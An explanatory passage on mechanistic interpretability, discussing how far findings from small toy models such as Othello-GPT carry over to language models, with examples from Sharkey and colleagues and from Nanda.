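Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a focus on small toy models may encourage methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety. Interference weights show how this could happen. Someone who tested a method only on networks with plenty of dimensions could come to trust the largest entries in a table.

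Nanda, who argues for studying toy models, notes that Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than it needs, whereas a language model always has less than it could use. A network with spare capacity can use a separate neuron for each board pattern, while a language model may have to use the same neuron for several purposes. The clear separation of roles among neurons in a game network could therefore be partly a result of its spare capacity.

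Toy models can be useful for testing interpretability tools even if not every mechanism carries over to larger models. If a tool can't explain a network with hand-set weights, there is little reason to trust it on a larger model. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a circuit-finding tool that its developers checked on a simple model with a known algorithm. They note that researchers can create more such tests by compiling short programs into network weights. A tool that passes may still fail on a language model, but the test can rule out bad tools with little effort.

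Sharkey and colleagues also compare small networks to the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in depth before moving on to other species. A good model organism for interpretability would be open, need little compute, be easy to retrain with different seeds and be representative of other networks. Small game networks meet the first three conditions, but researchers have to check whether each finding holds in other networks, as they did for induction heads and circles.

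Toy models can also help settle general disagreements, if they are complex enough that nobody knows beforehand what training will produce. Nanda recounts that, before the linear probes, two leading researchers disagreed about how Othello-GPT stored the board. Chris Olah predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, thought the representation was truly non-linear. Nanda found the linear representation in about 20 hours.
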